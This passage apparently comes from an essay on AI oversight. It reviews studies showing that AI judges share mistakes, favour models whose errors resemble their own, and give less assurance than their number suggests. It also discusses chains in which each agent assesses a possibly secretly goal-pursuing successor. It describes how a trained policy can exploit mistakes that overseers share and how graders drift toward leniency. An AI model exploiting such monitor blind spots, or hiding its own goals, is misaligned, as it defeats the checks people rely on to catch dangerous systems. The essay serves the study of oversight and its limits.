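*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how far models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right or both wrong on 82% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91%, a standard measure gives a score of 0.5, because 91% is halfway between the 82% expected by chance and the maximum of 100%. The paper refines this measure by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probabilities that models give to each answer.

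The researchers then had nine models mark other models' written answers to hard questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model, even though the Llama model was right more often on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

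Models' errors overlap even when the models are not from the same family. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. Models from the same developer agreed more on their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

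Kim and colleagues also used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because mistakes they shared with it were counted as correct. It also lowered the scores of more accurate models, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the judge had made a mistake. In a chain, each overseer judges a system more capable than itself, so it could approve shared mistakes and penalise correct answers. A judge that can check an argument would do better than a fixed answer key, which is one reason to ask for explanations.

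Consulting several judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges would provide as much information as $n$ judges with an average error correlation of $\rho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The ten main judges, five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but had a correlation of 0.56. These three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

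The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07. This suggests that small steps have a disadvantage that the formula of Engels and colleagues leaves out. They bring the overseer closer in capability to the system it judges, and models of similar capability may share more mistakes. Hossain and colleagues did not establish the cause. Question difficulty did not explain the pattern in the frontier models, and training smaller models on preferences did not reproduce it.

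These correlations can be applied to the chain of four steps that succeeds 33% of the time. Suppose developers add a second, equally good overseer at each step, and oversight fails only if both miss the problem. The following figures are arithmetic and ignore false alarms:

| Correlation between the two overseers' misses | Success at each step | Success of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 94% | 79% |
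| 0.07 | 93% | 75% |
| 0.56 | 84% | 50% |
| 1 (always the same) | 76% | 33% |

The second row is hard to achieve in practice because the models were not equally good: the small open ones were right only about 66% of the time. Hossain and colleagues tested the compromise by taking majority votes. On a general set of comparisons, the three frontier models alone were right 93.3% of the time, and a group of 11 that included five small models was right 91.5% of the time. On a safety set, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed group was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the frontier models alone.

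Different kinds of judge can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models that score work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and using the two kinds in sequence gained little. Some of these apparent errors may reflect unstated conventions or disagreement among the human raters, and the study covered only two decision models.

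All four studies used material that was fixed before the judges saw it. A policy trained against two overseers is rewarded for mistakes that both accept, but gains little from a mistake that either one catches. The two overseers could therefore come to miss more of the same mistakes during training, and a correlation measured before training would understate this overlap.

### Agents that vouch for their successors

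In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a chain that AI developers might build. In this plan, human researchers and copies of one agent estimate the probability that the next agent is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the risk looks low enough, developers deploy the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor. The plan relies on each gap between successive agents being small enough for the current agent to do the necessary research.

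Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessments could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes unlike any a person would make, and copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

Combining the results of several tests can also make a reader overconfident. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous agent would pass each of five tests 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, it passes all five about 0.03% of the time. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all five rest on the same false assumption, in which case the agent passes every test. Its chance of passing all five rises to about 5%, more than 150 times as high. A reader who treated the tests as independent would be far too confident, even if every report accurately described its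 own experiment.

For this reason, Bowkis and colleagues doubt that recursive reward modelling would solve the problem. Assistants can help the user check each test, but somebody still has to judge how the uncertainties in the tests are related. An assistant could do that too, but people are unreliable judges of it, so the user would struggle to train the assistant to do it well.

In most sciences, later evidence exposes such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them to give it up. But an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. The standard for passing an evaluation can also shift without anyone noticing. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that graders may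 become more permissive as systems improve themselves, so that acceptance rates rise even though capability hasn't.

Repeating the process adds to the risk. If oversight fails with probability $p$ each time developers use it, the chance of no failure in $m$ uses is $(1-p)^m$. Engels and colleagues use this to define a half-life, the time until a permanent loss of control is as likely as not. The half-life is seven uses if the chance of failure is 10%, and 69 if it is 1%.

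Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to find which mistakes judges share before relying on their votes. Developers could also give the same examples to each new overseer to see whether its standards have changed. People can supply the labels at the lower levels of a chain, but they can't judge the work unaided at the upper levels. Developers would have to use planted flaws or easier tasks there, and hope that an overseer makes similar mistakes on the work they need it to judge.
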